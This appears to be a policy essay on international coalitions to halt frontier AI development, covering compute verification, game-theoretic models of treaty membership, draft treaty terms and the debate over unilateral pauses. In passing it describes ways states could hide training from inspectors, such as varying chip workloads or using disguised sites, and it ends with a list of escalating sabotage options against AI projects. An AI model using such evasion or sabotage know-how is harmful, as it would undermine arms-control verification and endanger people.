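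*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes one such scheme. Each data centre would contain simple verification hardware, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked would analyse confidential records without revealing them. But Harack and colleagues judged that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computing and would need around five years of serious effort before they could. A coalition that wanted to halt sooner would have to accept more intrusive inspections or less certainty.

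Whether rivals agree to verification may depend as much on politics as on technology. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible. Rivals that expect deception may then take the calculated risk of accepting intensive verification.

### Compliance and capability

Members of a halting coalition need to know whether a partner's chips are training a frontier model. Inspectors can often find this out without revealing how good the partner's models are. The case for monitoring therefore conflicts less than it seems to with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams can take more risks when they know more about capabilities. That finding also concerns teams that have all joined a race.

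If the agreement collapses, members that had learned one another's exact capabilities would race with public information, which in the earlier example of a bloc and one outsider raised the risk of disaster from 33% to 42%. The higher risk lowers R, so a cheat loses more if discovered, and a lower chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. But it also makes the threat to restart the race less credible.

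By contrast, Sarah Kreps, in the Kreps and colleagues collection, thinks the main source of instability is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, because it leads to miscalculation. A coalition does need some knowledge of rivals' capabilities, since it can't work out how long it has to respond without knowing the size of its lead. A reasonable compromise is for inspectors to give members yes-or-no answers about compliance and a rough estimate of the lead, and to keep the details to themselves.

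### Finding training runs and hidden data centres

Monitoring is easiest at sites a country has declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method for telling training from the everyday running of finished models, using a power meter that takes at least two readings a second. The method limits the chance of a false alarm however long inspectors watch, and it works against most attempts at concealment, some of which also slow the training down. But one technique, varying the work the chips do, can defeat it, and in some cases the test would never detect the training, so a coalition couldn't rely on power readings alone.

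Violations at undeclared sites are harder to detect. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty simplifies the task by banning any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so an unregistered cluster above that limit would be a violation whatever it was computing. (The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

Inspectors could start by counting chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and predicts that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That remainder sets a rough but high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The paper describes a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult to conceal, although it can't rule one out.

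Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much investigators miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power has not been publicly reported. Intelligence agencies may know about some of the rest, and many of the chips may be running in well-known data centres, so the gap doesn't show how easily a country could hide a whole site.

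*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers hiding a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Cooling and power would be manageable, and heat sensors probably wouldn't detect the cluster. Maintenance would be a serious problem, because large clusters break down often. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

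Construction would also be hard to hide, because only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory. They also find that construction is the easiest stage to spot, which suggests that a country could evade detection more easily by finishing its secret site before the agreement began. The coalition would therefore need a good count of existing chips from the first day.

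Smaller sites are the biggest gap in detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at spreading training across many small clusters, which are harder to find. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would complete a 10²⁶-operation run in about nine and a half months, within the 12-month window at the start of Gan's pause. A cheater would need additional compute for experiments, but its site might still be too small for satellites to pick out.

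None of this evidence yields a detection probability. Combining methods helps if they are independent: three methods that each have a 12% chance of exposing a cheat would together have a 32% chance. But they may not be independent, since a well-guarded underground site might defeat all three for the same reason. A 32% chance of finding a 100,000-chip site within a year seems easy to believe, but the same figure for several small sites running an efficient algorithm would be little more than a guess.

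A hidden outsider won't admit inspectors, and Harack and colleagues say that satellites and spying can show only the broad outline of another state's computing, not what it is used for. Discovery also deters an outsider only if the coalition can then respond in a way that makes racing worse for it than halting.

Even if the risk of discovery deters no one, discovery lowers the arrival probability, q, by warning the coalition. In the earlier example with K = 5, the coalition would halt if q was no more than 46%. If an outsider left alone had an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence during the halt, the coalition would need at least a 43% chance of finding the project in time for halting to be worthwhile. That figure assumes the coalition can stop any project it finds.

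## How many must join, and who stays out

So far, the coalition has been modeled as a single player, except for the member that cheats. A real coalition would consist of states that each decide whether to sign and whether to stay. A state that dislikes the terms can leave openly, or never join and let others do the halting. Several states may do this at once, and each capable state outside the coalition is another developer that might reach superintelligence during the halt.

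Most of the theory on coalition membership comes from research on environmental treaties, where there is also no world government to make states sign or comply.

### Who gains by leaving and who by joining

A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces both tests to a 1983 paper on price-fixing cartels, where a firm outside the cartel gets the high price without limiting its own sales. In the usual treaty model, countries first decide whether to join. The members then choose the emissions that are best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself and still benefits from the members' cuts.

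Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994) found that typically only two or three countries join an environmental treaty unless they get some separate reward for joining. With the cost and benefit curves economists use most often, no more than four join, however many countries there are. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* concludes that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

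Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each one that restrains itself lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises every country's payoff, including its own, by 0.3. No country would restrain itself alone, because it would lose 0.7. If k countries join the coalition and restrain themselves, each member gets 0.3k − 1 and each outsider gets 0.3k.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
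|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – | 2.7 |

Three members would each lose 0.1 through restraint, so they would do better to give it up. Four is the smallest number of members that can gain from restraint. If one of the four leaves, the other three give up restraint and the leaver's payoff drops from 0.2 to 0, so all four stay. A fifth country already gets 1.2 without joining and would get only 0.5 as a member, so it stays out. The stable coalition has four members and achieves 40% of the total gain that all ten countries could have had.

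The stable number of members is the cost of restraint divided by the benefit each country gets from one country's restraint, rounded up. Cooperation therefore falls furthest short of the possible gain when restraint is most valuable. If one country's restraint were worth 0.6 to every country instead of 0.3, two members would be enough for restraint to benefit them, and they would achieve 20% of a much larger possible gain. At 0.15, seven would join and achieve 70% of a small one.

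Actual treaties have more members than this theory predicts. *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* (Harstad) reports that environmental agreements have 25 member countries on average, and that more than three quarters have more than five. This may be because many treaties require little of their members. In the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, 35 countries promised to cut emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) also finds that a coalition can be large if its members cooperate only partially. This finding is of little help to a halting coalition, whose members must stop completely.

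### Treaties that start only when enough states have signed

The ten-country example has a small coalition because a fifth, sixth or tenth member can leave without ending the agreement. Suppose instead that a minimum-participation clause makes the treaty take effect only if all ten sign and lapse if any of them leaves. Each country then gets 2 if everyone signs and 0 otherwise, so none can gain by free-riding. The countries still face an assurance problem, but it is mild because signing doesn't commit a country to anything until all the others have signed.

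The clause may not hold if a country refuses to sign. If nine have signed and the tenth holds out, the nine could drop the clause and go ahead, getting 1.7 each instead of nothing, while the holdout would get 2.7. A country that foresees this will hold out, and several may do so at once. In the example, the threat to abandon the treaty is fully believable only when there are four signatories, because if one withdrew, the remaining three would be better off giving up. One of Barrett's two models allows for this by considering only agreements that the parties would not want to renegotiate after a breach, and treaties still achieve little in that model.

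Much of the disagreement among theorists is therefore about what a country expects the other members to do if it leaves. Grabisch and colleagues describe one tradition that assumes the others carry on, which produces small coalitions, and another that assumes the whole agreement collapses, which can keep every country in. In a third approach, each country works out who else would leave after it did.

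It is reasonable to assume that an AI halt would collapse if one of a few major states left, but not if any other state did. If the United States or China left, the other would probably resume development, so each can expect its own departure to end the halt. If Portugal left, nobody else would resume development. The largest developers would therefore face something like a minimum-participation clause even if the treaty didn't contain one, provided that each would rather race than halt while a rival develops AI. The threat to restart after discovering cheating depends on the same condition.

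### Where the comparison with emissions breaks down

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes free-riding in AI in much the same terms as for pollution: countries benefit when others restrict dangerous AI, but prefer to keep their own advantages in developing it. The advantage matters more in AI because a developer that stays out of a halt might acquire power over the members, whereas a country that stays out of an emissions treaty only saves some money and enjoys a better climate. Keeping the developer in could therefore take a much larger incentive than the 0.7 that a country saves by leaving the ten-country treaty.

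Emissions cuts add up, so nine countries' cuts still help if a tenth refuses. But a halt to AI development only delays uncontrolled superintelligence if even one capable outsider goes on to build it.

This makes free-riding less of a problem among the states that could build one. Suppose only four of the ten countries are capable. Halting costs each of them 1, and every country gets 2 if all four halt but nothing if any of them continues. Each capable country nets 1 if all four halt. If one drops out, it gets 0, because the other three can't secure the benefit alone and have no reason to keep halting. Both all four halting and none halting are equilibria.

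The same structure gives each capable country a veto. Suppose one of them sees no danger and so would lose 1 by halting. The other three would gain 1 each, and the six countries that can't build a superintelligence would gain 2 each, for a total of 15 across the nine. They could easily pay the reluctant country to join, but the other three capable countries could then claim to see no danger either and ask for payment too.

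The example also leaves out breakout, in which a capable state drops out and may get a head start before the others react. A state that values that head start at more than 1 will leave, even if it is indispensable and so has no incentive to free-ride.

### What each extra outsider adds

If each outsider independently has a 5% chance of reaching superintelligence before the coalition can respond, the chance that at least one of n outsiders does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

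| Outsiders | Chance that at least one arrives in time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

Ten such outsiders would use up most of the 46% that the coalition could accept in the earlier example with K = 5. Threats that look minor in each country can together make halting a mistake.

In practice the outsiders would differ widely. Suppose one has a 30% chance and nine others have 1% each, for a combined chance of 36%. If the coalition recruited the strong outsider, the combined chance would fall to 9%. If it recruited all nine weak ones, the chance would still be 30%. The number of members is therefore a bad measure of a halting treaty, since most of the United Nations could join without reducing the risk much.

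It is also doubtful that the outsiders' chances are independent. If every outsider were waiting for the same leaked algorithm, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be closer to 5% than to 40%. If outsiders traded research or chips, each would have a better than 5% chance of success. The figures for three and ten outsiders are best read as a warning that small risks add up.

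Weak outsiders still cost the coalition something. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, lists several ways in which they do:

- The coalition has to watch them, and when it is small it has more outsiders to watch and fewer members to share the bill.
- A member could move forbidden research to a country outside the treaty.
- Researchers could emigrate, and since few people can advance the frontier, even a handful might matter.
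- Companies in the members' territory would face competitors without the same restrictions, and would lobby against joining.

Having to watch outsiders can make a small coalition fail. In the ten-country example, suppose watching each outsider reduces the members' combined payoff by 0.2, shared equally among them. With four members, each loses 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 each gains from the agreement, so the agreement fails. With five members, each loses 0.2 and still has a net gain of 0.3, so five becomes the smallest number that works.

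### Unequal countries

Models that drop the assumption of identical countries can produce larger coalitions that do less. Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Pavlova and de Zeeuw, in which large stable coalitions appear only if they include countries that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little from pollution. Those countries contribute little, so the treaty has more signatories but doesn't reduce pollution much. An AI treaty could have a related problem if it adds signatories that have no AI development to halt.

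Coalitions can do better when their members pay each other. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations* (Singer and Musacchio, 2010) applies the theory to 12 spacefaring nations that could each remove old satellites from orbit. A nation bears the whole cost of removing its own satellites, while everyone with something in orbit shares the benefit. Members that do less than their share of the work pay those that do more. Of the 4,096 possible groupings, 1,280 are stable. The best of these consists of the three nations with the most launches and the three with the fewest, and it achieves 46% of the clean-up that all 12 would achieve together.

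A figure of 46% is worth having for satellites but means little for a halt, since a coalition that covered 46% of the world's capable developers would leave the other 54% at work. The makeup of the best satellite coalition is more useful for planning a halt. It includes the three nations that account for nearly two thirds of launches, and it relies on payments to keep everyone in.

*Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) models regions that can join or leave a climate coalition as the world warms. Advanced regions form the core of the stable coalition, while emerging and developing regions move in and out. As temperatures rise, members cut emissions further below the level outsiders choose, which makes staying outside more attractive, and the coalition shrinks.

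They then add a tipping point, an abrupt change in the climate that causes extra damage and becomes more likely as temperatures rise. This threat makes each region somewhat more careful but increases free-riding by more, so the coalition shrinks and total emissions rise. In their simulations, the coalition shrinks again if the climate passes the tipping point.

This result casts doubt on the idea that fear of superintelligence will build a coalition. It applies best to states that believe the others' restraint will protect them. But if a state knows the halt can't succeed without it, a greater danger gives it more reason to stay.

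### Penalties for outsiders and rewards for members

A coalition can weaken the incentive to stay out by penalizing non-members. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, finds that without such penalties, the only stable climate coalitions cut emissions very little, but that small trade penalties make a large coalition stable. Members would charge a tariff on all imports from non-members, according to *A new model for climate treaties* (2014), a report by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis on a lecture Nordhaus gave there.

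A small penalty can be enough because it only has to exceed what a country gains by staying out. In the ten-country example, that gain is 0.7, which is the cost of restraint (1) minus the benefit the country gets from its own restraint (0.3). Any fixed penalty above 0.7 brings in all ten countries, and each ends up with a payoff of 2.

The size of a real penalty would depend on how many countries imposed it. Suppose each member's tariff lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.1 and leaves the member's own payoff unchanged. Four members can impose a loss of 0.4, which isn't enough to make a fifth country join. Eight can impose a loss of 0.8, which is enough to bring in the last two. Coalitions of four and of ten are both stable, but a coalition of four can't grow to eight one country at a time. It therefore matters a great deal which countries found the coalition, because two large economies could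 impose as large a penalty as eight small ones. The example overstates the coalition's strength, since tariffs also hurt the countries that impose them and outsiders can retaliate.

Cai and colleagues compare sanctions with "connection", meaning shared technology, lower tariffs between members, joint investment and similar benefits. Both sustain coalitions of about the same size. Connection leaves the regions better off in total, but sanctions cut emissions more, and this trade-off becomes sharper as a tipping point approaches. To keep every region in, the sanction rate has to be higher than the connection rate. The benefits of connection grow with the members' share of the world economy, so a small coalition can offer little to those who join.

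These results are about economies that can emit slightly more or slightly less, so they give a coalition concerned almost entirely with stopping superintelligence only a weak reason to prefer sanctions. A penalty matched to what a state saves by not restraining itself would hardly deter one that expects a decisive advantage from racing.

Sharing a frontier model with a new member would give that member a higher starting point for a breakout from the halt. Climate treaties don't have this problem, because better solar panels don't help a country to leave. Sharing access makes more sense than sharing the technology itself, since the coalition could cut off access if a member left. MIRI suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, with inspectors present.

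The coalition could also promise to share whatever superintelligence eventually brings. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) uses a model close to Tan's, in which the first laboratory to deploy keeps a share 1 − S of the prize and the others' share is S. Deploying first is better once the prize reaches

cost of deploying / ((1 − 2S) × chance that the AI is safe)

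With a cost of 1 and an 85% chance of safety, the threshold is 1.2 if S is zero, 2.4 if S is 25% and 5.9 if S is 40%. At 50%, nobody gains by being first. As in Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the threshold, but generosity to the loser raises it. However, it would be hard to hold a state to its promise once it had built a superintelligence.

### What the proposed treaty assumes about its members

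The draft treaty of November 2025 rests on the expectation that the United States and China would lead the coalition and could then bring in other potential developers or suppress their work enough to make it harmless. Scher and colleagues also expect nearly all other states to sign once they understand the danger, and economic sanctions could be used against those that don't.

The first expectation matters most, because the coalition the treaty describes requires both countries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The two countries have since agreed to hold talks, but this doesn't commit them to halting.

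The second is more plausible, because only a few countries are indispensable to making AI chips. According to MIRI, American companies design most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced ones. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the memory these chips use. A treaty that included these countries and China could leave everyone else without a supply of new chips, and their old ones would gradually wear out. Talent is also concentrated, with Scher and colleagues putting the number of researchers at the top AI companies at around 5,000.

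Taiwan is an awkward case, since most states don't recognise it and China claims it. The draft suggests copying an arrangement used to control nuclear weapons. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

In the theory's terms, the draft is a club, because only members may own or run large groups of AI chips, and only under supervision. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, pays the regular budget, so a small state could join at little cost. This partly addresses MIRI's worry about small countries and the expense of monitoring.

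The draft also penalizes leaving. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. Grabisch and colleagues find that a penalty for leaving can enlarge the stable coalition. In the ten-country example, any penalty above 0.7 would keep all ten countries in once they had joined. However, the penalty does nothing to attract countries that haven't joined, and might deter them.

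Penalties for leaving are also hardest to impose on the most important members. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so with two members it could never rule against either, although the draft allows states to act alone in an emergency. Even weaker states have left treaties despite severe penalties. North Korea, for example, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

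The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and those three and North Korea now have nuclear weapons. Four exceptions in more than fifty years is a respectable record for weapons that states can possess without using, but a halt to AI development with four exceptions would have failed.

The number of states that must join would probably grow over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41. Many more countries could then manage it, and the essential members could no longer be narrowed to a handful based on chip supply. The draft therefore bans much AI research as well as large training runs. Progress would slow a lot if the leading laboratories stopped,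 but outsiders could continue some of it.

In *The Coalition* (2025), MIRI argues from history that the United States and China would cooperate despite their rivalry if their leaders saw superintelligence as a threat as serious as those that united past rivals. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Germany together, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Venice and Spain, rivals in the Mediterranean, joined forces against the Ottomans.

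These cases show that bitter rivals can cooperate, but not how often they do, because every case is a coalition that formed. Each coalition also faced an outside enemy, and joining the Ottomans or the Japanese was not an easy route to supremacy for its members. In a halt, the leading members are themselves among the most likely sources of the danger, and they have the most to gain from a breakout. MIRI concedes that the threat isn't external in the usual sense. It also expects some powerful actors to want the prize so much that no threat would deter them, so the coalition would have to make it impossible for them to build a superintelligence.

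### Treaties that halt only if the danger is confirmed

A state that isn't yet convinced it should halt might accept a treaty that delays the decision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Companies could keep developing models above a set amount of training computation, but government AI safety institutes would audit them. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state responsible would have to pause the model's development.

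The condition here is evidence of danger, whereas in a minimum-participation clause it is that others have joined. But Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. They favour sharing benefits and restricting trade as incentives to join. One scheme they review, by Robert Trager and others, is close to Nordhaus's club. An international organisation would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

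A conditional treaty is easier to sign, since joining at first requires only some audits, but its stable membership isn't necessarily larger. If the ten countries thought there was a 50% chance that they would ever have to restrain themselves, the expected cost would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the expected benefit per member from 0.3 to 0.15. The ratio of cost to benefit would be the same, so the stable number would still be four. If the audits did find a danger, members would face the same choice about leaving as in an unconditional halt, possibly when they already had much more capable AI.

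The order in which states had to pause could also cause trouble. The most advanced model would probably fail an audit first, so the leading state would have to stop while others caught up. Members might be more willing to accept this if everyone had to pause after any failed audit, but they would then give up more by joining.

Evidence from an audit that several governments trusted might convince a state of a danger it hadn't seen, and so change its payoffs in a way that a club's penalties wouldn't.

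### Coalition models made for AI

Few formal models address who would join an AI halt, and apparently none calculates a stable membership as the environmental literature does. *Agreements Have a Clock* allows a state to refuse to enter an agreement, but includes only two states. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* allows any number of laboratories, but the number doesn't affect the threshold at which a laboratory deploys. It argues that having few laboratories makes it easier to find partners and notice violations, though each deal would still take effort to negotiate and verify.

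*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, by researchers at the AI company Conjecture, includes more kinds of state but describes scenarios instead of solving for an equilibrium. It assumes no agreement exists. Superpowers race until one of them dominates, humans lose control of AI, or a major war breaks out. Middle powers have real influence, but they can neither compete in the race nor force a superpower to stop. Their remaining option, which the researchers call the "Vassal's Wager", is to side with a superpower and hope that it wins, keeps control of its AI and then respects their sovereignty.

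This helps explain why middle powers might want a halt more than superpowers do. Racing is worth very little to them, so they give up little by joining a coalition. Forethought, a research organisation, likewise thinks it would be very hard for middle powers to catch up with the United States, and advises them to build other sources of leverage, such as factories and semiconductors.

The Conjecture researchers have since designed a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower. It would come into force once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, a threshold that the European Union and India together would roughly meet. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with non-members, and the penalties would grow if those countries came closer to superintelligence. The threshold keeps early members from having to confront a superpower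 while they are few. As more countries joined, those staying out would lose more, as in the example where a coalition of eight could bring in the last two.

The most capable developers would begin outside such a coalition. Until one of the superpowers joined, the coalition would do little to reduce the chance that somebody reached superintelligence, but it would be useful for the pressure it could apply. Applying that pressure would be a burden on its members, and either superpower could try to buy them off or threaten them one at a time. Middle powers that control part of the chip supply chain would have the most leverage, but would probably also face the most pressure to leave.

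## What the coalition can do about an outsider that keeps going

Besides applying economic pressure, the coalition can lower the outsider's payoff from racing alone (B), raise its payoff from a joint halt (J), or stop its project by force. Any of these has to take effect before the coalition's lead runs out. The outsider will ignore a threat unless the coalition would rather carry it out than drop it.

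The coalition's options depend largely on whether the outsider prefers a joint halt to a joint race. In a prisoner's dilemma it does, so a bargain is possible. An outsider that sees no danger in AI may prefer the race, with the ranking B, R, J, E, which game theorists call deadlock. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that someone who doesn't believe in the danger may rush ahead whatever others do, and may not even want a deal in which everyone slows down.

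### Halting first and resuming if nobody follows

Suppose an outsider in a prisoner's dilemma values racing alone (B) at 3, a joint halt (J) at 2, a joint race (R) at 1 and halting alone (E) at 0. If the coalition halts for good, the outsider gets 3 by racing and 2 by halting, so it races. If the coalition will resume as soon as it sees the outsider racing, the outsider gets only 1 by racing, plus the value of its short head start. Halting still gives it 2, so it does better to halt if the head start is worth less than 1.

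The promise to resume also makes halting first safer for the coalition. Suppose the coalition gets 3 from a joint halt, 1 from a joint race and 0 from halting alone, and the outsider will never halt first. A permanent halt is worthwhile only if the outsider has at least a 33% chance of following. If the coalition can instead try a pause and resume when the outsider doesn't follow, and a failed pause lowers its payoff from racing by 0.2, a 9% chance is enough.

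The longer a trial pause lasts, the more of its lead the coalition loses. In the earlier example, where an outsider draws level after 12 months, the catch-up formula gives a loss of 16% of the lead for a one-month pause and 41% for a three-month pause. But a short trial may end before another government has decided anything. When the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to talk about superintelligence, they allowed until November to begin the talks.

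For the threat to work, the coalition must also prefer resuming the race to staying exposed, the same condition that applies to restarting after a member cheats. The threat does not deter an outsider in deadlock, which would be glad to see the race resume.

The AI Futures Project recommends this kind of restraint to the United States. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing while trying to slow China down.

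Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. In the passage Lifland quotes, he also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on evidence of danger, so a rival can't trigger it by stopping.

Anthropic has nonetheless offered some restraint of its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research and development. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Steps this small give up little of a developer's lead, but they also give a rival little evidence of its intentions, since a developer that meant to race could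 take them without losing much ground.

### The argument over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander started a dispute about unilateral pauses with his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alexander's definition. Under this definition, careful companies and countries must stop even if they expect others to keep racing, and they have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Careful employees must also resign, including those who work on safety.

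Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, and that many of the futures that go well will come from what he calls Plan C. As Mowshowitz summarizes Alexander's argument, some actions that make a global pause more likely also reduce the chance of surviving without one. If the developers that care most about safety leave and the race continues, they leave it to developers that care less.

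The strength of this objection depends on how much a careful developer's exit would raise the chance of a global pause, and how much more dangerous the race would be with a careless developer in the lead. Suppose, with arbitrary numbers, that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving under a global pause, 50% in a race led by a careful developer, and 30% in a race led by a careless one. If a global pause has a 10% chance of happening while the careful developer stays in, the overall chance of survival is 54%. If the careful developer left for good, its exit would have to raise the chance of a pause to 40% to keep the chance of survival at 54%.

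One developer's departure seems unlikely to have that large an effect. But if nobody can make superintelligence safe in a race, and the chance of survival is 30% whoever leads, leaving is worthwhile even if it makes a global pause only slightly more likely. People who agree on how much a departure would raise the chance of a pause may therefore still disagree about whether a developer should stop alone, because they disagree about how much a careful winner would improve the chance of survival.

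Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked the weakest kind of pause. Irving argues that a conditional or limited pause is better. A leading company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments to raise capability, and resume if others don't pause in response. Its staff would keep their jobs and work on safety and products during the pause.

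In the example, suppose a failed trial pause lowers the chance of surviving the subsequent race from 50% to 45%. To break even, the pause then has to raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to 20%, instead of to 40%. Irving's version answers much of Alexander's objection, provided that the company still has a useful lead when it rejoins the race. Keeping staff on product work helps preserve that lead, but it also weakens the signal because the company gives up less by pausing.

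Irving also disputes the idea that companies would be more willing to promise to pause if others do than to simply pause. To keep such a promise, a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped or were about to, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that pauses first can define the pause to suit its own teams and adapt the definition later with other companies and governments. It would still have to judge, from ambiguous evidence, when the attempt had failed, but by then it would already have stopped and given others something to respond to.

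Plan C itself also drew criticism, including from *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. As the essay describes the plan, careful companies race to widen their lead, pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, use the lead to work on safety, and release their system at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin argues that this is in practice the same as an openly nationalistic plan to win, because both rest on the belief that one's own side can be trusted with the most powerful AI.

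An outsider deciding whether to halt sees a developer racing and cannot check that the developer means to stop later. If the outsider would halt only alongside a partner that had halted, Plan C gives it a reason to race.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander as preferring a mutual pause that includes governments, followed by a pause among the most careful companies, though he accepts that the companies may fail to arrange one. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, criticizes people for confusing mutual and unilateral pauses. In its dialogue, an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead during a unilateral pause, while the supporter is proposing that both countries stop training new models and keep using their existing ones.

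The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Alexander wants a joint halt, and Irving wants to resume if one doesn't follow. They disagree about who should stop first. Mowshowitz agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for the global pause to fail, but doesn't think every person or group has to. He is unsure how calls to stop would affect the fallback, but expects reasonable calls to help it on balance.

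### Spending a lead or leaving the race

Carlsmith distinguishes two options for a single developer or state that the debate often treats as one. It can "burn a lead", slowing down for as long as it stays ahead, or it can drop out and accept that others will pass it. Plan C is a way of burning a lead.

A developer can burn its lead, which means slowing down while it is still ahead. This risks little, but as Carlsmith points out, the slowdown can last only as long as the lead. If every careful developer races to build up a lead to burn later, the race gets faster and each may end up with only a small lead. Dropping out of the race has no such time limit, but the developers who stay in still pose the original danger. A developer might drop out anyway because it refuses to be the one that causes a catastrophe, or because it wants to follow the policy it hopes others in its position would follow.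 It could also put more of its resources into safety research and share the results.

Restraint can last longer when a group adopts it together, and Carlsmith uses an example of an assurance game to show why the group may stay together. Each of two countries sees a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, coming first lowers the risk from 60% to 50%, so each country has a reason to rush too. If the rival is going slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so each may prefer to go slowly too.

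The same figures can be used to calculate how likely an outsider's arrival must be before a coalition should abandon its halt. Suppose the coalition would win a race 80% of the time, so that racing carries a 52% risk of extinction. If it halts, the risk is 60% if the outsider arrives and 10% if it doesn't. For a coalition that cares only about survival, halting is better as long as the outsider's chance of arriving (q) is below 84%. A coalition that also cares who shapes the world after a safe success would set a lower limit.

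An outsider's chance of catching up grows the longer a halt lasts. Carlsmith uses an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, an outsider with a tenth of the coalition's computing power would match the coalition's paused systems in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress might be slower with most of the world's laboratories closed, or faster if AI did the research.

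Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of restraining outside developers for at least a few years by controlling chips, but probably not for decades. He also thinks it may need the threat of force in case cooperation breaks down.

### Threatening to disable the project

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), centres on that threat. It describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The paper compares this to nuclear deterrence, except that the threatened response destroys an AI project instead of a country.

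The responses get more severe by stages:

- Spies find out what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
- Insiders or hackers quietly damage the training data, the model or the chips, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.
- Open cyberattacks shut down cooling systems or nearby power plants.
- Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres.
- As a last resort, states threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

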